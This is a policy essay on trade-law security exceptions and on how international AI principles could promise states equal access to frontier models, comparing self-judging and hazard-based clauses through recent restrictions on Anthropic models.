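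The remark makes sense if governments care about how their partners see them. An importer that has proved injury under a demanding procedure can show that it had a reason for its restriction, which it cannot do by merely citing security. The United States, for example, let a panel rule against its cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota rather than cite security.

Still, Ghana, the European Economic Community and the United States all relied openly on the security exception, so Pelc goes too far in writing that governments avoided it "at all costs". Other scholars described the restraint more cautiously. Alford (2012), in *The Self-Judging WTO Security Exception*, found it curious that states rarely invoked the exception in bad faith. Voon (2019), in *The Security Exception in WTO Law*, wrote that the new disputes had broken with a "culture of restraint".

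Perhaps governments refrained from using Article XXI for so long because they feared others would copy them. That would also explain why their restraint ended suddenly, since this fear deters a government only while others hold back. Once a few large economies cite security to justify ordinary trade protection, the next government has less to lose by doing the same.

### Retaliation as the price

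If fear of being copied no longer deters governments from invoking security exceptions, the countries they harm can retaliate directly. Maruyama and Wolff (2023) propose that WTO panels stop ruling on whether security justifies a measure. In return, any member hurt by the measure could immediately withdraw trade concessions from the government that took it. The Cato Institute's *Closing Pandora's Box* similarly recommends the rebalancing process that WTO members already use for safeguard tariffs.

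China's mineral bans are the best evidence that retaliation can work, since the United States suspended part of its export controls in the deal that eased China's restrictions. But Canada and China also retaliated against the metal tariffs, and the main rate on steel still doubled to 50 per cent. In June 2026 President Trump lowered some metal tariffs for particular trading partners but added products such as steel racks, according to the Congressional Research Service.

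A more basic weakness of retaliation as a test of security claims is that it discourages the measures a government wants least, whatever its reasons for wanting them. A president may value a tariff that wins votes in a steel town more than a modest but real improvement in security. Retaliation also does little for small countries like Nicaragua.

Arms-control treaties mostly have no exceptions, so their drafters rarely have to decide what a government must give up to use one. Rosendorff and Milner note that the main American-Soviet missile treaties allowed withdrawal but no temporary escape. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic demands over missiles than over imports. The Non-Proliferation Treaty follows the same pattern, so a government that wants a bomb has to leave the treaty and explain why. This is much harder than citing an exception, which probably helps explain why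 so few have left.

### When security takes in the economy

Escape clauses suit temporary emergencies. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government incurs a penalty for using the clause and then resumes keeping its commitments. Heath (2020), in *The New National Security Challenge to the Economic Order*, argues that much of what governments now treat as a security threat has no end point.

During the Cold War, most governments thought of security in terms of conflict with another state. Heath traces how the idea has since widened to include dangers not caused by an enemy, such as pandemics and climate change, and dangers from private groups, such as terrorism and organised crime. Governments now regard more industries as sensitive and treat some emergencies as permanent. Today's main rivals also trade within the same system, whereas the Soviet Union was outside the GATT.

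Some of this widening served the people who promoted it. Defence agencies wanted to keep their budgets after the Soviet threat ended, and campaigners found that the word "security" helped their causes. The Clinton administration cited security to argue for China's entry into the WTO, whereas its successors now cite security as a reason to keep chips from China.

Heath worries more about governments that make new security claims in good faith than about those that lie. A court with a settled idea of security can reject a pretext, but it loses that standard when the idea is changing. Mutual restraint also weakens, because governments have more occasions to cite security and more to gain from it. Several of the cases support this. Tribunals accepted that economic collapse in Argentina and drug trafficking in Colombia could threaten essential security, though neither danger involved a hostile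 state.

The American metal tariffs show the change most clearly. Section 232 requires officials to recognise "the close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation" to national security. Controls on dual-use technology have spread for a similar reason. According to *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, governments use export controls and investment screening to protect their "global leadership" as well as their security.

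The order on Anthropic's models does not fit the explanation. It was among the broadest measures because it covered every foreigner in the world, but the stated fear was an old one, that hostile military intelligence services would get hold of a weapon. The economic idea of security is also older than Heath's account might suggest, since Sweden used it to justify import quotas on shoes in 1975. The change seems to be that governments of large economies now act on this idea and no longer feel much need to apologise for it.

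Heath's argument is also stronger for chips and routers than for steel. The panels readily rejected the defence of the metal tariffs. Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues add that the GATT protects "essential" rather than "national" security, which suggests that a government's domestic definition is not enough. A court can therefore still reject some claims, even if difficult cases are becoming more common.

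Heath (2020), in *Trade and Security Among the Ruins*, recommends looking for methods between court rulings and pure self-restraint. Governments could discuss security measures in organised political forums, require their own agencies to follow fair procedures, or pay some of the costs that their measures impose on others. Heath warns that every such method means giving up either oversight or flexibility, and would let different institutions choose different methods. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do about a government that refuses all of these methods.

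### The power of the state invoking the clause

In its dispute with Nicaragua, the United States kept a GATT panel from examining its security claim, in large part because of American power. A government with less influence could hardly have done the same.

Power seems to have little to do with who invokes an exception. Weak states have used exceptions freely, as Ghana did against Portugal, while Britain, a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the Security Council, withdrew its derogation after losing in court. Power matters more afterwards, when a government has to absorb retaliation or decide whether to obey a ruling.

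### What the counts measure

Several organisations count security measures, and nearly all their totals have risen. But the organisations count different things, and none counts how often a government used a treaty exception to break a promise of equal treatment.

Formal disputes are the narrowest measure of the exception's use. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* discusses eight episodes under Article XXI from 1949 to 1996. WTO panels decided seven complaints between 2019 and 2022. The higher rate partly reflects the end of governments' power to veto panels. Counting disputes also leaves out measures that nobody challenged, such as the 1962 embargo on Cuba.

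The WTO also collects notifications of import and export restrictions from its members. In 2015 its secretariat reported on those that governments had justified under Article XXI, as described in *QRs Notified with a GATT Article XXI Defense* (2015). Such a list comes closest to counting invocations, but it relies on self-reporting, which many governments neglect.

Steil and Harding (2024), in *Soaring Abuse of "National Security" Exceptions Has Wrecked the Multilateral Trading System*, count notices of proposed product rules that mention national security. There were a record 95 in 2024. Lower-income and lower-middle-income countries filed 66 of them, compared with almost none in 2019. The products included cocoa beans, animal feed and doorframes. Doorframes have no obvious connection to national defence, and Steil and Harding reasonably suspect protectionism. But a country that files such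 a notice is not invoking Article XXI, and its rule might not discriminate between countries.

Global Trade Alert, a project that records trade measures worldwide, uses the broadest definition. Sancho (2026), in *The Services Turn in Trade Securitisation*, counts 327 measures affecting services in the first half of 2026 for which governments gave a security reason, more than in any full year before 2025. Sanctions over the conflicts involving Russia and Iran make up a large part of the total. Excluding sanctions, measures affecting services still rose more than sixfold between 2022 and 2025, and those affecting goods rose about two and a half times.

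Sancho includes any measure with a stated motive of national security, supply-chain security or geopolitical concern. One example is a set of Thai tax incentives for two data centres. Thailand would not necessarily need a security exception to offer such a subsidy. The figures are therefore better evidence of a rise in stated security motives than of a rise in broken commitments.

The record of Section 232 is more informative, because it shows how one country has used one law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States began 24 investigations or related actions between 1962 and 1995 and found a threat in 8 of them, 7 of which involved petroleum. It conducted only two more before 2017. From 2017 to early September 2026, it completed 17 investigations and found a threat in 16.

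The share of investigations that found a threat rose from a third to 94 per cent. This does not prove that officials have lowered their standards, because they may now be investigating only products for which they expect to find a threat. But the petroleum cases concerned a fuel that armies cannot do without, while the recent cases include lumber. Not every finding led to discrimination, since some led only to negotiations or a working group.

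These counts don't show whether governments without an exception would have dropped the measure, broken the treaty openly or never joined it. Ideally, researchers would give an exception to only one of two similar groups of states and observe both for decades. No such comparison exists, and governments choose their treaties for reasons that also affect how they behave afterwards.

### An illustrative example with twenty measures

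The strictest check is not always the best, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state wants to take 20 discriminatory measures, of which four have a real security ground and 16 are pretexts.

With no check, all 20 measures pass, including the 16 pretexts. A check that stops 12 of the 16 pretexts lets 8 measures pass, half of them real. A stricter check also blocks 1 of the 4 real measures, so it is worth considering only if it stops more pretexts than the milder check. If it stops the same number, 7 measures pass, 3 of them real. If it stops all 16, only 3 measures pass, all of them real.

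Suppose two such states are deciding whether to sign a treaty with each other. A state gains 1 point from a pretext and either 10 or 20 from a real security measure, depending on how dangerous the world is. The other state loses 2 points for every measure that passes. The last two columns give each state's total, which is its gains from its own measures minus its losses from the other's.

| Check | Real measures that pass | Pretexts that pass | Total if a real measure is worth 10 | Total if a real measure is worth 20 |
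|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or no treaty | 4 | 16 | 16 | 56 |
| Stops 12 pretexts | 4 | 4 | 28 | 68 |
| Stops 12 pretexts and 1 real measure | 3 | 4 | 20 | 50 |
| Stops 16 pretexts and 1 real measure | 3 | 0 | 24 | 54 |

A treaty with no check on security exceptions leaves both states no better off than having no treaty, because they go on doing everything they wanted to do. If a genuine security measure is worth 10 points to a state, both states gain by joining even under the strictest check. If it is worth 20, they refuse to sign under that check because each would get 54 points instead of the 56 it gets by staying out. Both would gain from a treaty with the milder check in either case. Governments that fear for their survival can therefore have an honest reason to reject strict review, even if they also dislike other countries' pretexts.

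Rosendorff and Milner's compensation requirement can do better still under these assumptions. If a state must give up 2 points in compensation for each measure, it will drop every pretext, because each is worth only 1 point, and keep all four real measures. Nobody has to judge its motives, and each state ends up with either 32 or 72 points. But if an election makes one pretext worth 3 points to the government, the government will give up the 2 points and use that pretext.

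The two states in the example are equally strong. Suppose instead that one is so large that the other cannot hurt it. If a real measure is worth 10 points, the large state gets 56 points with no check and 44 with the milder check. It has no reason to accept any review unless the other state offers something else it wants.

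## Security clauses for frontier AI principles

Since 2019, governments have agreed on non-binding principles and declarations about AI. Eight of them, from the OECD AI Principles to a declaration that the United States and nine partners signed in November 2026, contain no promise to give countries equal access to frontier models. They also have no security exception, because they leave governments free to discriminate.

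### What the existing texts promise

The older texts are about discrimination between people. Under the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, everyone who develops or uses AI should respect equality and non-discrimination. The Hiroshima guiding principles, which the G7 issued in 2023, set much the same expectation for organisations that develop advanced AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union listed fairness and bias mitigation among the issues they had to address. A bank whose AI system refused loans to women would go against all three texts, but a government that cut off every customer in Brazil from a model would not, because the texts concern how AI systems treat people rather than which countries may use them.

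The Group of 20 large economies (G20) uses "non-discriminatory" in a sense closer to trade law. In Brazil, ministers wanted a digital economy that was "open, fair, non-discriminatory" (G20, 2024), and South Africa's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025) used similar words. At Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, ministers wrote more specifically that technical standards help the economy when they foster "non-discriminatory, and transparent market competition" (G20, 2026). A government that wrote a standard around a domestic company's product would go against this idea. But the idea protects companies that want to sell AI, not buyers such as a French hospital that loses access to an American model. The WTO agreement on services has a similar gap.

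In the same statement, the ministers encouraged all G20 members to "promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models". This is probably the most useful existing phrase for a government seeking a promise of access, but another government could promote access and still choose who gets it.

The ministers also endorsed the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which go further in the other direction. They call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", describe international cooperation as voluntary, and mention support for domestic technological capabilities. A member that reserved a new model for its own companies could cite the reference to domestic capabilities in its defence.

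The G7 issued its *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) at Evian five days after the United States barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage on energy and other commodities. In their one paragraph on frontier AI, they asked finance ministers and cybersecurity experts to study the risks and opportunities.

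Other recent texts are about sharing AI's benefits. According to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries, including the United States, endorsed the declaration at a summit in February 2026. It emphasises that AI's benefits should be equitably shared. In September, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. They want to manage the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

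Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, expressing a shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all". The governments included Britain, France and Japan. The US government did not sign, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did.

Sharing benefits is different from treating countries equally. The United States could sell a model to everyone on identical terms, and the gap would still widen if Kenyan hospitals could not afford it. A discount for Kenya could narrow the gap, but it would be unequal treatment. A country might also benefit from a medicine that researchers discovered with a model its own scientists are barred from using. Governments could therefore honour the Call and the Paris Declaration, at least on paper, while barring some countries from the best models.

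The San Francisco Declaration is the only one of the eight texts mainly about protecting technology. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed the *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity* of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains. Its members recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but they resolve to safeguard sensitive technologies together. They also affirm that economic security is "fundamental to national security".

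Their broad definition of a sensitive technology covers any that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage over the participants". It also covers anything whose unauthorised transfer could pose significant risks to the participants' economic and national security, even if no hostile actor is involved. Before the signing, European governments objected to vague definitions and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The European Union, which had joined Pax Silica in June, did not sign.

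During the June dispute, the European Commission made the clearest official demand for equal treatment between states. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, it warned that security measures should not discriminate against partners. This demand covers only partners and leaves open which states count as partners.

### A promise and three possible exceptions

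Suppose governments agreed that "no participating government will, by order or request, make a frontier model less available to another participant's people, firms or public bodies than to its own or those of any other country." This combines national treatment with most-favoured-nation treatment. It needs both because an order that bars every foreigner treats all foreign countries alike, and so would comply with most-favoured-nation treatment alone.

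The drafters could attach no exception at all, or choose one of three clauses:

- **A self-judging clause** would allow any measure that a government "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests.
- **A hazard clause** would allow measures that are "necessary" to protect those interests against listed dangers: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over an AI system; and use of the model by a hostile state's armed forces or intelligence services. The Paris Declaration already names all but the last.
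- **A hazard clause with conditions** would also require the government to notify the other participants within two days and give reasons within 14. The measure would lapse after 14 days unless the government renewed it, for up to a year at a time, and the other participants would discuss each renewal.

The time limits are illustrative. No court would apply these clauses, so the table shows the verdicts a fair-minded government would probably reach.

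| Exception | Order against all foreigners | Refusal to one hostile state | Head start for domestic firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Self-judging clause | Allowed, for as long as the government likes | Allowed for any model | Probably allowed |
| Hazard clause | Allowed at first, then hard to defend | Allowed for dangerous models | Allowed only if the firms need time to repair a weakness |
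| Hazard clause with conditions | Lapses after 14 days unless the government renews it | Allowed, with an explanation at least once a year | Allowed only for the repairs, and the government has to explain them |

### An order against all foreigners

A government that learns users can get around a model's safeguards against hacking may bar all foreigners from the model, as the United States did in June 2026. If the government has promised to treat foreign and domestic users alike, and the promise has no security exception, the ban breaks the promise, however real the danger. The government could keep the promise by suspending the model for its own citizens too, but its power companies and banks would then lose a tool they use to find flaws in their software.

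The self-judging clause would easily excuse the order. Barring foreigners keeps out at least some foreign spies, so the order has a plausible connection to security. The clause has no time limit, so a government could leave the order in place for years.

The hazard clause lists cyber attacks, but the government must also show that it needs to bar everyone. On the first evening, it can argue that it has not had time to distinguish a Canadian hospital from a front company for a foreign intelligence service, but that argument weakens with time. Two weeks into the American order, officials were already exempting users by employer, and a British bank could have asked them to vet it in the same way.

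It would help to add the opening words of GATT Article XX, which forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. The government would then have to explain why a user in Toronto was more dangerous than one in Ohio. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) found the significance of the American order in "its failure to distinguish between adversary and ally", and having to make that comparison would have exposed the failure at once.

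The conditions would have made little difference to the length of the order. It began on 12 June and, without a renewal, would have lapsed on 26 June, four days before the United States withdrew it. Peer reviewers would hardly have had time to meet. Allies would have gained more from the duty to give notice and reasons, because they would have known which hazard concerned the government and roughly how long their companies would be without the models. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a republished Axios article, reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. An end date would matter more if the next order lasted longer.

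### A refusal to one hostile state

Suppose country B's intelligence service has used an AI model to attack country A's power grid. A responds by barring everyone in B from using a new model that is even better at hacking.

If B has not joined the agreement, A owes B nothing under it. Some AI companies and governments favour a members-only group of this sort. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the two companies' heads proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules at Evian, though the meeting produced nothing binding. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, the "trusted partners" that G7 leaders discussed there could be countries or companies.

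A smaller group can agree on equal treatment more easily, but the promise is worth less. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) doubts the G7 approach's claim to universal legitimacy, noting that it excludes China altogether. China has also objected to such groups. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, an editorial in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, called Pax Silica an "exclusive small circle" that its members were building in the name of security.

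A non-discrimination commitment is harder to agree on in the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia. Without a security exception, one member would have to give another a better hacking tool or break the commitment, so it would probably refuse to sign. This is the best argument for having an exception.

The self-judging clause would solve A's problem, but it would also let A deny B's schools a model that helps with homework. The hazard clause suits the danger better but is hard to apply because frontier models are general-purpose. The model that helps with homework may also find flaws in a power grid. Anthropic addressed this by releasing Fable 5 with safeguards and restricting Mythos 5. Under the hazard clause, B could reasonably ask for the safeguarded version, and A could refuse if it had evidence that the safeguards did not work.

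The conditions would require A to explain itself at meetings that B attended. B would call the refusal a pretext, and A might come to see the review as a chance for B to spread propaganda. Renewal could also become a formality. Britain's detention power needed yearly approval from Parliament, which could have withheld it, but the other participants in a non-binding agreement could only complain. Still, A's allies would hear its reasons every year and could decide whether they still believed them.

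### A head start for domestic firms

In the last case, a government reserves a new model for its own software companies for six months. It argues that the country cannot be secure without a strong software industry.

The argument that a weak software industry threatens national security has a good chance of success under the self-judging clause. The WTO panel in the Russian transit case would not let a government relabel a commercial interest as a security interest. But a government that sincerely believes that economic strength is security has not relabelled anything, and a signatory of the San Francisco Declaration could point out that it had affirmed this belief in writing with nine others. The hazard clause would rule the argument out because its list of hazards does not include a weak software industry.

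The government might then give a different reason. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

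This makes some sense, because a model that finds software flaws endangers every unpatched system, and the people who maintain those systems should have it before attackers do. But the British institute is a testing body, and keeping the model from it protects American systems only if the institute might leak or misuse it. The official Politico quoted first gave a different reason, "Because they're American companies", which has nothing to do with a hazard.

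Other governments could distinguish protection from favouritism by asking who gets the model first and for how long. The danger of cyber attacks would explain giving it to power companies and hospitals a month early so they can repair their systems, but not giving it to software companies six months early so they can develop products for export. A government required to give reasons and an end date would have to answer both questions, whereas under the hazard clause alone its partners might never learn who had received the model.

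### Do non-binding principles need an exception?

A lawyer might think security clauses pointless in non-binding principles, because a government can depart from such principles without breaking any law. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes a related complaint, that an AI standard with voluntary compliance is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

Governments act as though the wording of political promises matters. The OECD's voluntary commitment to foreign investors has a security reservation, and governments revised its wording in 2023. Wording also spreads from non-binding texts to binding ones. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both closely follow the OECD's definition of an AI system, and the drafters of a later treaty could borrow a security clause just as easily. Ignoring voluntary standards can also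 have consequences. Brookings gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignored them ended up on a blacklist in the financial markets.

The objection does apply to the self-judging clause. Criticism is the main consequence of departing from a non-binding promise, and a clause that lets each government decide for itself when the exception applies removes most of that criticism, because the government can say that it has kept its word. Having no exception would be better. A government in a real emergency would then depart from the principles and explain why, and its partners would probably accept a good explanation.

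The hazard clause is even better in a group that includes rivals, because it gives a government an honest way to refuse a dangerous model without abandoning the promise. The United States may not accept such a clause, however. It wants the WTO to recognise that each member judges its own security, and it is unlikely to seek less freedom over AI models than over steel.

### Secrecy

A government can give reasons for a measure without revealing secrets, such as the way around Fable's safeguards, although officials may also say that it cannot. It can name the model, the type of danger, the users it has barred and the date when the measure ends. Britain gave about as much detail when it notified its derogation over al-Qaeda in 2001. The signatories of the Paris Declaration accepted a similar distinction when they agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their model evaluations in a standard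 format.

Other governments are less likely to believe a summary that leaves out the evidence. Nuclear suppliers can rely on international inspectors, and the nearest equivalent for AI is a foreign testing institute. If American officials had let the British institute try the method in June, it could have told other governments whether the danger was real without revealing the details.

That depends on the institute having access. Its director told a parliamentary committee in September that it had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the White House's policy may not have been as uniform as the official claimed. A duty to give reasons would be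 much more useful if it came with a duty to let at least one foreign institute check them.

### Models that nobody should have

Equal treatment allows a government to withdraw a model, as long as it withdraws it from everyone. Some people will argue that a sufficiently dangerous model, such as one that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, should not be available to anyone. The Call for Control points in this direction by asking UN members to explore an institution that would convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

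A restriction on "everyone" seldom covers the government that imposes it. Country A might ban a model at home and abroad while its own intelligence service went on using it. Country B would then have good reason to feel less secure, although A's companies had gained nothing over B's. No major power is likely to promise equal access to its best cyber weapons, so a realistic text would have to exclude what armed forces and intelligence agencies use themselves. The exclusion should be worded exactly that narrowly. The Council of Europe convention excludes activities "related to" national security, and similar wording here could extend the exclusion to a private company that tests software for the army, along with all its civilian customers.

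Equal treatment also has a drawback when a government is unsure how dangerous a model is. If it is not allowed to bar only foreigners, it might bar everyone, and hospitals at home and abroad would lose access to a model that might have been safe. But having to restrict its own voters may make a government more careful, as it seems to have made Britain's Parliament in 2005.

### Access that companies control

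The most serious objection is that companies decide who may use their models. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that China recently complained about its lack of access to Anthropic's most powerful models. But no lasting American restriction prevents Anthropic from supplying such models to Chinese customers. The company itself refuses to do so, and a US government promise not to discriminate would not affect that refusal.

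Governments can also discriminate through companies without issuing an order. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked it to, according to Minval Politika's account of a Financial Times report. Politico then reported that the White House had made such a request, though Anthropic has not said whether that was why it limited access. An informal request leaves no document that another government can challenge. The model promise therefore covers requests as well as orders, and the duty to notify would have to cover them too.

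Companies could make their own promise to publish their criteria for access to restricted models and apply them to applicants from every participating country. A German power company that was rejected would then know whether the reason was its security practices or its nationality. Companies would not have to offer every model to every customer. They may lack computing capacity or find a country's laws too burdensome, and they have good reason to vet people who want a model without safeguards. Nine companies made promises in the Paris Declaration and endorsed widely available AI, but none promised to publish such criteria and apply them across countries.

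A company's promise would still be subject to the law of its home country, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June. The two promises are most useful together. If the government has promised to announce any order or request and the company has promised to publish its criteria, a customer who loses access can at least find out whether the government or the company was responsible.

### The G20 in 2026 and 2027

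The next opportunity to change the wording is in December 2026, when G20 leaders are due to consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption in Doral, Florida. The United States, which is hosting the summit, proposed the text, and ministers from every member, including China and Russia, have already endorsed it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the agreement an "enormous amount of work", so the United States has little reason to reopen it, least of all to restrict its own freedom over American models.

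Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said that AI will be at the centre of it, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. His government has reasons to want firmer rules on access, since its testing institute has missed a major model and British companies lost access to two others in June. But Britain, like Japan, signed both the Paris and San Francisco declarations within a week. It has endorsed both AI that is widely available to all and a definition of sensitive technology broad enough to justify withholding it. It would have to decide which position it wants the G20 to follow.

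The G20 members seem unlikely to all agree on a list of hazards by the end of 2027, because the United States and China would each want a list that covered the other's conduct. A duty to give notice of restrictions and set an end date is a more modest request. President Macron argued at Evian that making Mythos more widely available was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be cut off at any moment. The same argument applies to advance warning. The United States would give up very little by telling customers how long a restriction would last, and its companies would find it easier to sell to them. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, asked for something similar when he told Axios that partners should be part of the process "rather than having something that gets imposed".
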